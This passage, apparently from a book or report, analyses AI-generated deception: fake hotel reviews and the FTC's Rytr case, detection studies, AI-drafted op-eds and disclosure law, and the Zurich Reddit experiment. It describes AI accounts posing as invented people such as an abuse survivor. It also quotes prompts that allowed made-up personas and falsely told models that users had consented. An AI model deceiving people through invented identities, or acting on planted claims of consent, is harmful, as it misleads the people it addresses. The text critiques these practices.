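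The new majority's reasoning is also weak where it writes that the complaint "itself acknowledges" honest uses of the tool, including writing a first draft. In the paragraph it cites, the earlier majority wrote only that the service produces genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little effort, which it meant as an accusation. Still, the absence of any posted review is a real gap, and no court ever ruled on either version of the case.

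Suppliers can still be liable after the reversal. Ferguson's test is whether the supplier knows, or has reason to know, what the customer will do. Rytr's form had fields for a name and a title, and nobody typed their plans into it, whereas the candid owner of the Vantry tells the model his plans. The Rytr case did not address whether a company "knows" what a customer has told its chatbot, but on the dissenters' standard, granting his request would be worse than granting any request the FTC showed in Rytr's records.

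### The rule on posted reviews

On the day it released Rytr, the FTC sent ten companies warning letters about fake or otherwise prohibited reviews under a separate regulation, the Consumer Review Rule. The commissioners had adopted the rule unanimously in August 2024, and it took effect that October. It bars businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025).

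The owner of the Vantry breaks this rule when he posts his review. He does not obviously break it by asking for the text, because the rule defines a consumer review as one that somebody has submitted and a site has published. The evidence against Rytr never showed that any review had reached that stage. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the two actions together as a shift from policing the tool to policing the people who publish fakes.

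In published answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff explain that the rule covers claims about a reviewer's experience but not opinions. It applies to a business that invents a customer's hotel stay, but not to a guest who says she liked a hotel she hated. Staff also say that actors praising a product in an "obviously fictional" television commercial are not giving testimonials. The rule defines a testimonial by what consumers are likely to believe, so this exception requires that viewers can tell the scene is fictional, even if the advertiser and the actor have agreed that it is.

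Under the rule, ordinary consumers cannot be liable for the reviews they write. A website that merely hosts reviews is not liable either, and has no duty to check whether they are genuine. The rule gives the traveller no right to sue, so she depends on the FTC finding the hotel. The FTC's first steps have been modest. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the ten letters as the agency's first public enforcement under the rule. The FTC did not name the recipients, and the template states that the letter is not a formal finding. Its sample accusation is that a business paid employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family, which does not require AI.

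The UK and the European Union also ban fake reviews. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited submitting or commissioning them since April 2025. Sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out, which the FTC's rule does not require of American sites. The Act also bans offering traders a service that facilitates fake reviews. This ban comes closer to covering a company like Rytr than the American rule does, though a general writing assistant is a less clear case. The EU has listed submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews among its always-unfair practices since May 2022. Traders there also may not claim that reviews come from people who bought the product without taking reasonable steps to check.

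### Whether anyone can spot a fake

This matters less if shoppers can recognise an invented review. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran three studies to test whether they can. The researchers took 25 reviews of home and kitchen products from a large collection of Amazon reviews and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more. Drawing on their analysis of thousands of real reviews, they told o1 to vary the length, put minor criticisms in four-star reviews, hint at memories of using the product, and make about five mistakes for every ten reviews.

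In the first study, 288 British adults, recruited to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity, judged all 50 reviews. They were right 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They accepted 66 percent of the real reviews as real but identified only 36 percent of the fakes. Their confidence averaged 67 out of 100. Neither confident people nor those familiar with language models did better than others, though younger people did slightly better. Accuracy rose a little with practice and then levelled off at around 51.5 percent.

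In the second study, seven leading models of early 2025 judged the same reviews, three times each. None scored above 50 percent accuracy, and the worst scored under 36 percent. As a group they caught 9 percent of the fakes. Grok-3 called every review real, so it scored exactly 50 percent. The o1 model, which had written all the fakes, recognised about 1 percent of them. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the most reviews fake. It caught 31 percent of the fakes but also mislabelled most of the genuine reviews.

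The third study examined which reviews people and models misjudged. The higher a review's star rating, the more likely people were to call it fake, whether or not it was, so they judged highly rated fakes well and highly rated real reviews badly. Meng and colleagues call this a scepticism bias. Most of the models tended to classify any review as real, which the researchers call a veracity bias. This tendency was stronger for long reviews, so the models were more accurate on real reviews and less accurate on fakes as length increased.

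A dishonest seller could exploit this bias by adding mild criticism to a fake review. The Vantry review mentions a slow lift and noisy Fridays, which makes a sceptical reader more likely to accept it as genuine. The same bias leaves people particularly exposed to fake bad reviews, so the owner might gain even more by writing one about the guesthouse across the harbour.

The number of fakes matters most, and the experiment had only 25, all written by one model and all about household goods. The correlations in the third study are based on just 25 reviews of each kind. The researchers also had to assume that their Amazon reviews were honest, although some could be fakes written by people. Participants knew that they were looking for fakes, and half of the reviews they saw were fake. Shoppers are usually less alert, so they would probably do no better.

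The models' scores are more likely to be out of date, because several generations have followed the models that Meng and colleagues tested. The study also used general chatbots with a plain instruction, not software built to detect generated reviews, so the chatbots' poor result in 2025 doesn't show that automatic detection is hopeless. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Salminen and colleagues in which people struggled to recognise AI-written reviews and a specially trained model did well. They also cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

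Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not reliably identify fake reviews. It would flag a real guest's review that a model had tidied up, and pass a fake that the hotel owner had typed himself. Travellers need to know whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel, and the wording cannot establish that. Meng and colleagues therefore recommend checking the purchase. This makes a fake more expensive, because the owner would have to book his own rooms, but it can't show that a paying guest is telling the truth.

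### How many there are

AI-written reviews are also hard to count, because a platform's count of the fakes it has removed depends on how good it is at finding them. The UK's Department for Business and Trade estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was likely to be fake, with most of the fakes being positive. It defined a fake review as one that does not reflect a genuine experience and is designed to mislead, as Meng and colleagues explain. The estimate therefore includes fakes that people wrote, and it does not give the share that came from a model. It also dates from early in the spread of chatbots.

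The FTC took the Rytr figures from the company's own records, so they count AI-written reviews directly, but they don't show how many were posted. It is not known who or what wrote the one in ten reviews on a platform, or where, if anywhere, the 83,000 reviews from one subscriber were posted, so there is no sound way to work out from these figures how many reviews on a given site a model wrote.

### Invented stays, real notes and test data

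The commissioners argued about a single tool that people used, or could have used, for different things. Someone who stayed at the Vantry might give a model these notes: three nights in March, harbour view, good bed, slow lift. If the model turns them into a paragraph, the result is her review. She had the experience and can check each sentence, and readers are right to believe that a guest is reporting on her stay. The review contains no falsehood, so it needs no exemption for performative falsehoods.

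It becomes necessary if the model adds a detail that isn't in the guest's notes, such as the woman at the front desk who remembered the daughter's name. This is the same problem as in the dog shampoo example, on a smaller scale. A guest in a hurry may leave the sentence in because it sounds nice, and perhaps she will half believe it. The model can prevent this by comparing the draft with her notes, then leaving a gap for her to fill or asking whether anything about the staff stood out. Rytr's software did neither, and Holyoak's defence of it would have been much stronger if it had. FTC staff apply much the same standard to businesses, which should not write a customer's testimonial without a reasonable basis for thinking it true of that person's experience.

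Reviews written as test data are entirely false but usually harmless. A programmer building a booking site, for example, needs some reviews to see how the page looks. Meng and colleagues needed convincing fakes to test whether people could recognise them, so they asked for text that readers could not tell from ordinary Amazon reviews. Without context, a seller's request might look the same. A rule against writing any false review would have stopped the experiment, even though its participants knew that the set contained fakes and no shopper bought anything because of them.

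A model can sometimes separate these uses by whether the request names a real business. A programmer and most novelists can work with an invented hotel, while a dishonest owner needs the name of his own. If the model offers to use a made-up name, an honest user loses little by accepting, and insisting on the real one is some evidence of a dishonest use. The offer isn't much of an obstacle, because anybody can change the name back afterwards. The number of reviews is better evidence, though only the AI company's records for the whole account will show it. A page layout might need thirty reviews and a study a few hundred, but it is difficult to think of an honest purpose for hundreds of reviews of specific businesses, including garage door companies in 13 cities.

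## Opinion pieces written by AI and published under a person's name

An opinion piece can be worth reading even if the named author didn't write it, because readers can judge an argument without knowing who put it into words. So it is less obvious what they lose when a model writes one than when it writes a hotel review, which is useless to a traveller if its writer never stayed at the hotel.

Suppose the city plans a tax of four pounds a night on hotel guests, and the owner of the Vantry hotel asks a model for six hundred words against it. He asked for one side only, so he knows the draft is one-sided. He reads it, changes two lines and sends it to the local paper. The paper prints it under his name as an op-ed, an opinion article by someone outside its staff.

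The paper's readers could be wrong about any one of four things and right about the rest. The first is the facts, since the model may have made up the draft's claim that bookings fell by a fifth in a town up the coast after a similar tax. The second is what the owner believes, if he doesn't mind the tax and signed only because the local hoteliers' association asked him to. The third is who wrote the words. The fourth is whether the owner exists, if somebody invented him to make the argument more sympathetic.

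### What ghostwriting already leaves open

Newspapers were printing ghostwritten opinion pieces under well-known names long before chatbots. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, describes the usual arrangement for politicians, executives and heads of charities. A staff member or outside consultant talks to the person whose name will appear, writes the piece, and gets their final approval.

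Readers of a senator's op-ed have therefore never known who wrote it. They haven't known for certain whether the senator believes it either, but they have some assurance because somebody asked the senator what she thought and she approved the result. A ghostwriter can also get facts wrong, but ghostwriting rarely leaves any doubt that the named author exists, since a ghostwriter works for a client.

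Richard Tofel, whose newsletter Kennedy quotes, thinks readers probably understand roughly how op-eds get written, and that disclosure is therefore less pressing for them, even when AI did the composing. If he is right, readers take the byline on a public figure's op-ed to mean that the person approved the words, not that he wrote them. Tofel gives no evidence for this, and it is more plausible for a president than for a hotel owner in the local paper. He still expects editors to find out who or what wrote the piece and to make sure that the person who signed it stands behind every word.

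Kennedy would rather newspapers disclosed both ghostwriters and AI. He expects disclosure to weaken a chief executive's argument and thinks it should, if the executive couldn't be bothered to write it. Researchers have tested whether labels have that effect. Kennedy is more lenient about speeches, because a speaker at least has to deliver the words.

A human ghostwriter normally has to ask the client what to say, but a model can write six hundred words from the instruction "against the hotel tax", choosing the reasons as well as the phrasing. The named author may end up signing arguments that had never occurred to him. He may agree with them once he reads them, but readers can no longer assume that someone asked for his views before writing the piece.

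### Who is making the claim

In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the idea of a speaker into three roles. The *animator* physically produces the words. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the wording. The *principal* is the person whose position the words express and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. When an aide drafts a minister's statement and a press officer reads it out, the aide is the author, the press officer is the animator and the minister is the principal.

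In the case of the hotel tax, the newspaper is the animator, the model is largely the author, and the owner is the principal. The byline correctly identifies whose position readers are reading. The fake hotel review had no principal, because it described a stay that never happened and only a real guest could be committed to that claim.

This makes a large difference to the exemption for performative falsehoods. When the model drafts the case against the tax, nobody sincerely asserts it. When the owner reads it, agrees and signs, he asserts it himself, so his readers are right to take it as sincere. Most of the text therefore doesn't deceive them, even though they can't see that it began as a performance. But the invented figure about the town up the coast is still false after he signs. He believed it, so he hasn't lied, but he is answerable for it and has inadvertently deceived his readers.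 If he secretly thinks the tax would do no harm and signs anyway, he lies to them under the traditional definition, just as he would have with a human ghostwriter.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has analysed *proxy assertion*, in which one person asserts something through another. On his account, it depends on the second person having a recognised role as spokesperson. When a minister gives a press officer this role, and the journalists in the room accept that she has it, her words commit him much as his own would. She is not speaking in her own voice, so she can announce a policy she privately dislikes without claiming to support it.

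A ghostwriter is not a proxy in this sense, because readers see only the signer speaking. That is accurate enough if he has read the text and adopted it, but not if the hotel owner sets up an agent to write and submit a column every week and never looks at the results. The agent resembles a spokesperson in that he has authorised the columns and can hardly disown them. But the paper's readers have not agreed to hear from a spokesperson and don't know that one exists. They believe they are learning what a hotel owner thinks about parking charges, when he may have no opinion about them. The shift from drafting to sending therefore matters here too, because it removes the step in which the signer adopts the argument as his own.

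### The Druckenmiller dispute

On 24 August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticizing Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond market. It attracted attention partly because Druckenmiller had been something of a mentor to Bessent. Readers soon noticed phrases typical of chatbots, and some posted results from Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. The next day, in an interview for NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller confirmed that he had written it with AI.

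"Of course I used AI," he told the Washington news site. He said he now writes everything with it, for the same reason he uses a calculator for maths. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He said he could not see why the question was relevant, since his name was on the piece and the message was his.

Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s editorial page, defended Druckenmiller. He said in a statement that the test was whether a piece reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. He added that the paper had known Druckenmiller for years and that nobody could doubt this was his genuine opinion. In a column quoted at length in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026), Gigot wrote that his own staff must write their own work, because readers need to know that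 the section isn't handing its "ideas or prose" to a machine. He argued that outside contributors are different because they are not professional writers, and many politicians and chief executives already employ speechwriters. He suspected that Druckenmiller's staff had helped with his earlier pieces too.

In Goffman's terms, Gigot splits the author's role in two, requiring a contributor to have chosen the sentiments but not the words. This standard is coherent and protects readers from being wrong about what Druckenmiller believes, but it leaves them to guess who wrote the sentences. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the *Journal* disclosed no use of AI when it published the piece and added no note after he confirmed it. A reader would have to know that the page has one rule for columnists and another for guests.

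The standard is also hard to apply because a draft can change an argument. Susie Banikarim makes this point about the calculator comparison in Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop*, writing that a calculator performs a discrete task but cannot build a complex financial model or decide what assumptions go into it. A language model can propose assumptions as well as sentences. Druckenmiller has spent decades in the bond market, so he probably recognised which suggestions to reject. The owner of the Vantry knows about hotels but may know very little about taxation, so he would find that harder.

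Some critics objected more to the secrecy than to the use of AI. The investor Jason Calacanis, quoted by Nover, called it "unforgivable" for a public figure to publish an AI-written piece without saying so in the first sentence. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, thought the *Journal* should at least have disclosed it. But many of Druckenmiller's intended readers didn't mind. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) reports that his argument got more attention in the financial world than his method, and that some people there praised the method.

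Earlier that month, the *Financial Times* had added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, telling readers that he had used AI to condense a longer draft and that the paper's code of conduct prohibits AI in the writing process. Druckenmiller's readers got no such note, though his use of AI seems greater than Hausmann's shortening of his own draft.

### What other newspapers allow

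Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, then asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would follow the *Journal*. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, summarises the answers. None of the editors who replied was willing to. The *Los Angeles Times* lets contributors use AI for research and reporting but does not accept generated text. *USA Today* allows only basic spelling and grammar checks. Editors who didn't reply may be more permissive, so the survey doesn't establish that the *Journal* is alone. (The summary is itself an AI draft that Abu-Fadel edited, as a note at the bottom explains.)

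Helen Jung of *The Oregonian* raised an objection to these policies. She pointed out that newspapers already run pieces that a politician's or chief executive's press team has drafted or reworked, so it would be hard to defend a rule that stopped people without such staff from tidying their own prose with AI. She still opposed letting AI generate the argument or the draft.

Her objection is strong against a rule that bans AI but does not cover staff ghostwriters. If readers are entitled to the signer's own words, the senator breaks the rule as badly as the hotel owner does. Kennedy would require disclosure for both and Gigot would permit both, and each position is consistent. Banning only AI needs another reason. One possible reason is that a human ghostwriter normally has to find out what the client thinks, although a busy press officer may skip that step. Another is that an aide who invents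 a statistic can lose her job. Neither reason shows that a particular AI-assisted op-ed is worse than a particular ghostwritten one.

Some politicians have also begun using AI to write op-eds published under their own names. New York Focus' *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026) reports on 54 op-eds that three news outlets had published since May under the names of elected officials in the state. Its reporters ran the pieces through Pangram, an AI detector, and contacted the officials whose articles it flagged. Those who acknowledged using AI included the mayor of Albany and the governor's running mate. Abu-Fadel writes that the detector flagged most of the pieces, though she puts the total number of pieces at 43.

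### How often it happens and how rarely anyone says so

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected about 186,000 articles that some 1,500 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The AI detector Pangram labelled about 9 percent of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. They also collected about 45,000 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, going back to August 2022.

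In the summer of 2025, opinion pieces in those three papers were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged as their news articles, but both rates were low. Russell and colleagues give 4.56 percent for opinion, or about 156 of 3,420 pieces, and 0.71 percent for news. Pangram labelled most of the 156 "mixed", meaning part human and part AI-generated, and about 20 entirely AI-generated. Over the three years, 219 authors had at least one flagged piece. Most were occasional contributors, and several veteran columnists had almost no flagged pieces.

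A "mixed" label cannot show what the AI did. The author might have written everything and had a model smooth the style, or might have given a model an outline and pasted in the result. In Goffman's terms, the detector picks up some of the wording but cannot show who chose the sentiments, and it is even less able to show whether the signer believes them.

The researchers checked 100 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, to see whether they disclosed AI use. Only five did, and these covered topics such as the weather and air quality. Ninety-one of the 100 newspapers had no public policy on AI. The sample came from the general collection of newspaper articles and contained only texts that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated, so five in 100 is not a disclosure rate for op-eds. However, Russell and colleagues say that AI use in the opinion pieces was almost completely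 undisclosed.

The 2026 version of the paper adds an accuracy check, in which AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain hallucinated claims, meaning claims a model made up. This is directly relevant to the invented statistic about the town up the coast, but it covers news, and op-eds may contain more or fewer such claims. The articles also date from the summer of 2025, and small papers with few staff used AI most, so weaker checking may explain part of the gap.

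The 2025 version of the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* lists seven authors, four of whom worked for Pangram. Those four had a commercial interest in showing that Pangram's detector works and that newspapers need one. But some of the paper's evidence doesn't depend on trusting them. The detector flagged only 0.1 percent of the opinion pieces from 2022, when almost nobody was writing op-eds with chatbots. If it often mistook journalists' prose for a machine's, it should have flagged more of those pieces. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of the 2025 figure, unless people have started to write more like chatbots.

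The researchers also compared Pangram with a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98 percent of the articles Pangram labeled "human" but only 78 percent of those Pangram labeled "AI." The researchers think most of the disagreement arises because the two programs treat mixed texts differently.

A later count by the news site Semafor suggests that the practice has spread. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, tested 310 guest pieces that the same three papers published over about a month in the summer of 2026. Pangram labelled 10 as AI, meaning at least 80 percent of the text, and another 40 as partly AI, which together make up 16 percent of the pieces. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Albergotti looked only at guest contributors, while Russell and colleagues also counted the papers'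 own columnists, who seldom use AI.

### A flag is not proof

A detector's low error rate across thousands of articles doesn't establish how any one of them was written. Pangram labeled a *Washington Post* essay by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, 100 percent AI-written. Schnell told Semafor that the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. The label could be correct and his account honest, because a model asked to refine a few arguments can rewrite every sentence around them.

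In other cases the author denies using AI at all. The AI detector Pangram attributed more than 70 percent of a *New York Times* essay of 25 November 2026 to AI. Its author, the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, that he had written it himself and had not used AI for it or any of his other pieces. He said that at most he had occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. The essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the paper's editors, and he asked whether writers must now document their process in case they have to defend themselves. The score is not proof that his account is false. An editor can question the writer about such a score, but a reader who sees a screenshot of it has no way to do so.

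Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers collect a statement about AI use with every outside submission. *The Washington Post* already required one when Albergotti ran his test, and Pangram flagged 17 of its guest articles as partly or wholly AI-written. Some of those flags may be mistaken, and some contributors may have thought that light editing with AI didn't count. A required statement means that contributors can't hide AI use just by not mentioning it; they have to lie. This gives honest contributors a reason to ask what the rule covers, but it does very little to stop someone who is also using a false name.

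### Contributors who may not exist

In June 2026 the magazine *Science* published an article about how the heartbeat affects the brain, under the name Caroline Williams. The real Caroline Williams, an established freelance journalist in Britain, had not written it. Someone had used her name and past work to get the commission. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, by Tom Zeller Jr., reports that the magazine's editors and the people interviewed for the article had dealt with the impostor only by email. After publication, Pangram's analysis of the pitch and the first draft indicated heavy use of AI. *Science* removed the article about three months after it appeared.

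The article was an accurate news story, so nobody's opinions were at issue. Its readers were wrong only about who had written it, but that was enough for *Science* to take it down. A byline gives editors and readers someone to contact with a question or complaint, and this one led to Williams, who knew nothing about the article. On Ludwig's account, words spoken in a person's name commit her only if she has given someone the role of speaking for her, and Williams had not. She wondered how many editors now had her on a list of people to avoid.

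The case also hurts people who never read the article. Brendan Maher, the features editor of *Nature*, had received an AI-written pitch from the same impostor. He told Zeller that he now has to distrust anyone new who approaches him, and that this harms junior journalists.

Policy Options (2026), a Canadian public policy magazine, removed an article that September published under the name Daniel Robson because it could not resolve concerns about the contributor's identity. Those concerns don't prove that Robson doesn't exist, and they aren't evidence that AI wrote the article. Removing an article over unresolved doubt is a stricter standard than the *Journal* needed with Druckenmiller, because Gigot had known him for years, an advantage editors lack with contributors who are strangers to them.

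Before chatbots, anyone who invented a contributor also had to write articles good enough to satisfy an editor. A model removes most of that work. Russell and colleagues describe one outlet they examined, *Argonaut*, as an entirely AI-generated newspaper with invented reporters. They looked for details about its staff and found none.

Speaking to the writer is a better test than running a detector. Zeller runs the science magazine *Undark*, which once received an elaborate pitch about a Vietnam-era scheme to draft men with low IQ scores. His team suspected AI and insisted on speaking to the writer. She turned out to be a young woman, perhaps even a child, who said she was in Pakistan. She did not know the material in her pitch, so she could not have answered for the article. *Undark* also makes contributors tick a box to confirm they have read its ban on AI-written text, but Zeller says this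 has made no difference. Phone calls take time, however, and a small local paper that receives forty letters about a hotel tax is unlikely to call everyone who sent one.

### Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, anyone who uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if the text is published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The duty falls on the *deployer*, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the hotel tax example, the deployer would be the owner, who used the model in the course of his business, not the company that made it.

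Under the Act's timetable, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, about three weeks before Druckenmiller's op-ed appeared. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including Article 50's deadline for makers of existing systems to add machine-readable marks to their output. It proposed no change to the date for disclosing that published text was written by AI. A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

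The Act then exempts text from disclosure if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. An ordinary newspaper op-ed meets both conditions. The Act can apply to AI users outside the EU when people in the EU use the output. If it covered the *Journal*'s page, Druckenmiller would very probably have had no duty to tell readers about the AI. The same goes for the owner of the Vantry once an editor at the local paper has gone over his piece.

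This resembles Gigot's position more than Kennedy's. The exception makes sense if the aim is to have somebody check the facts and answer for mistakes, since an editor who reviews an article can do both. It gives readers no right to know who wrote the words, or whether the person named at the top believes them. It would probably also have allowed the false Caroline Williams article to run without a label, because *Science* had edited it and was responsible for publishing it.

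The disclosure rule still covers text that no human has properly reviewed or that nobody takes responsibility for. A site like *Argonaut* would have to label its articles if it published them in the EU without human review. The case of the hotel owner whose agent submits a weekly column is less clear. If the newspaper edits the columns, the exception applies even though he has never read them. If the agent posts them straight to the hotel's website, he has to disclose the AI, at least for columns on matters of public interest such as a city tax.

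Article 50(4) also covers deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The word "evidently" means the audience must be able to see that the work is art, satire or fiction, so a private understanding between the person who made the video and the model would not be enough.

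## In-character messages sent to real people

When a model writes to a stranger in the voice of an invented person, nobody holds the position the words express, but the stranger may still answer, confide in the character or do what it asks. By contrast, the owner of the Vantry, who signed an op-ed that a model drafted, is a real person, and a reader who disagrees can write back to him. A message can also respond to what one person has just said, while a fake review has to suit anyone who comes across it.

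Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to join debates on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post opinions there and invite others to argue against them. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, they publicly award it a "delta". The accounts left 1,783 comments without disclosing that a model had written them.

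### The invented debaters

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short draft of the results, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could be tailored to them. In the third, the team used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained further on old comments that had earned deltas.

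The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model picked one in a knockout tournament. The account then waited a random ten minutes to three hours before posting the winner.

Some of the AI-generated comments on Reddit were written in the voices of invented people. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a comment about immigration whose fictional author claimed to have a Hispanic wife. It described her parents' arrival from El Salvador, her father's amnesty in 1993 and the voting habits of both sides of her family.

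A researcher read each comment before it was posted to check for harmful or unethical content. This safeguard did not help here because the researcher wanted the recipients to believe the comments.

### What the forum's users had agreed to

The researchers told the moderators that they had tested persuasion in "an ethical scenario", because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. This is partly reasonable, since the forum requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the original post, and its users therefore expect one-sided argument. If a model had only made the case against a user's view, readers would have known that they were getting one side.

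The model's posts argued for a side, which the forum's users accepted, but the users had not agreed to invented lives. A user who reads that a counsellor has seen something happen in her practice takes it as testimony, as a traveller does a hotel review. Users can judge an argument about teachers' pay for themselves, but they can't check what a stranger's clients said.

Willison recalls an earlier case where Meta's AI accounts joined Facebook groups and one of them claimed to have a child in a New York school programme. That claim was also false, but unlike the Reddit accounts' posts, it carried a label showing that it came from Meta AI, so a parent reading it had a reason to doubt that the child existed.

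### "You are allowed to make up a persona"

Raphael Wimmer found a document with the prompts that the Zurich team planned to use, and Willison reproduces part of it. The team told the models to use any persuasive strategy except "deception and lying about facts and real events". It then allowed them to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

Taken literally, the two halves of the prompt conflict, because someone who makes up a past experience is lying about whether an event really happened. The prompt makes sense only if "facts" means facts about the world, such as crime figures or the text of a law, and not facts about the speaker. A model that followed it would be willing to make up a sexual assault survivor, though not a statistic about sexual assault.

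This permission makes the survivor a performative falsehood. The researchers asked the model to play her, and both understand that she is invented. An exemption that depends only on what the user and the model understand would therefore cover everything she says, even though the team banned deception in the same prompt, because the ban leaves out the kind of falsehood the recipient was most likely to rely on.

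In practice, a false claim about the speaker can also mislead readers about the world. The immigration comment is about one man's in-laws, but its point is that immigrants who followed the rules favour strict controls. A reader who believes the model's invented family is real has gained a small piece of false evidence about immigrants in general.

Reddit readers' scepticism doesn't show that they have agreed to read fiction, though it could be offered in defence of the prompt. People there use pseudonyms, some invent stories, and a sensible reader discounts what strangers say about themselves. That may well lower the weight she gives to any one anecdote, but a debater who thought readers gave his invented experiences no weight would have little reason to include them.

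### The false claim of consent

In another prompt, the team told the models that the users taking part had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and that the models need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had done neither and didn't know there was a study.

Unlike the first prompt, which widens what a model may invent, this one changes the information the model is given about its readers. If the forum's users had really volunteered for an experiment in which some replies came from invented people, the comments would resemble the teacher's exercise, whose pupils know that some of the reviews are fake. The same could be true of messages to volunteers in a properly described persuasion study, and even a strict rule about audiences might allow them.

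The false claim of consent therefore defeats both the all-audience rule and the looser exemption if the model relies only on what the user tells it. A model could conclude from its instructions that every reader understands the frame, and send an abuse survivor a message from a made-up fellow survivor. The researchers would be at fault for supplying the false evidence, but the recipient would still be deceived.

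Even so, the claim of consent did not cover everything the team used it to justify. Donating her data and waiving privacy would permit a model to read someone's old comments and guess her age, but would not mean she had agreed to let an imaginary counsellor argue with her. Even if it accepted everything the prompt asserted, a careful model could have detected that the claim of consent did not mention the personas.

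If it had been able to look up the forum's rules, it could also have checked the claim against them. The researchers admitted that their experiment broke the forum's rules against AI-generated comments. Thousands of people on a forum that bans such comments are unlikely to have agreed to receive them.

### Persuasion rates and Willison's objection

The team reported that 18 percent of the personalised comments earned a delta, against 17 percent of the generic ones and 9 percent of those from the specially trained model. Just under 3 percent of direct replies written by people earned one. The personalised comments ranked above about 98 percent of the forum's experts, meaning frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

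Guessing the author's age and politics seems to have added very little. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 13 to 25 percent for personalised comments and 12 to 23 percent for generic ones, so the small difference between them could easily be chance. The gap between both groups and ordinary human commenters is much too large to be chance.

Willison offers another explanation. The models were allowed to invent a life story to fit each argument, while an honest human debater can draw only on his own life. The result might show that making up experiences gives any debater an advantage, human or AI. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed a group of AI comments without personas or a group of people who were allowed to lie, and the draft describes neither.

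The comparison with humans is imperfect on Willison's account too, because some of Reddit's human debaters surely also invent things. The models had other advantages as well, since the system chose the best of 16 attempts, whereas most people post their first. But his objection is serious because it attributes the comments' success to the same falsehoods that the exemption might excuse. If he is right, the comments persuaded people through their personas, and a rule that removed the personas would remove much of the effect.

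The figures should also be read with caution because the team dropped posts that were later deleted, leaving only 478 of the 1,061 the system had replied to. A delta shows that someone acknowledged a good point that day, but not that their view changed for long. The team reports that no user raised a concern that AI might have written the comments. The disguise was therefore good enough for the setting, although some readers may have had doubts and not voiced them.

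### The reaction and the decision not to publish

The moderators told the community about the study in April 2025, after the researchers had contacted them. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but said that the topic was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Reddit suspended the accounts. Retraction Watch reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

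Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself. It works because people believe they are arguing with others who mean what they say, and she asked whether they would keep believing that. A loss of that trust harms even users who never received one of the 1,783 comments. For example, a real survivor who posts there now faces readers who wonder whether she is a bot.

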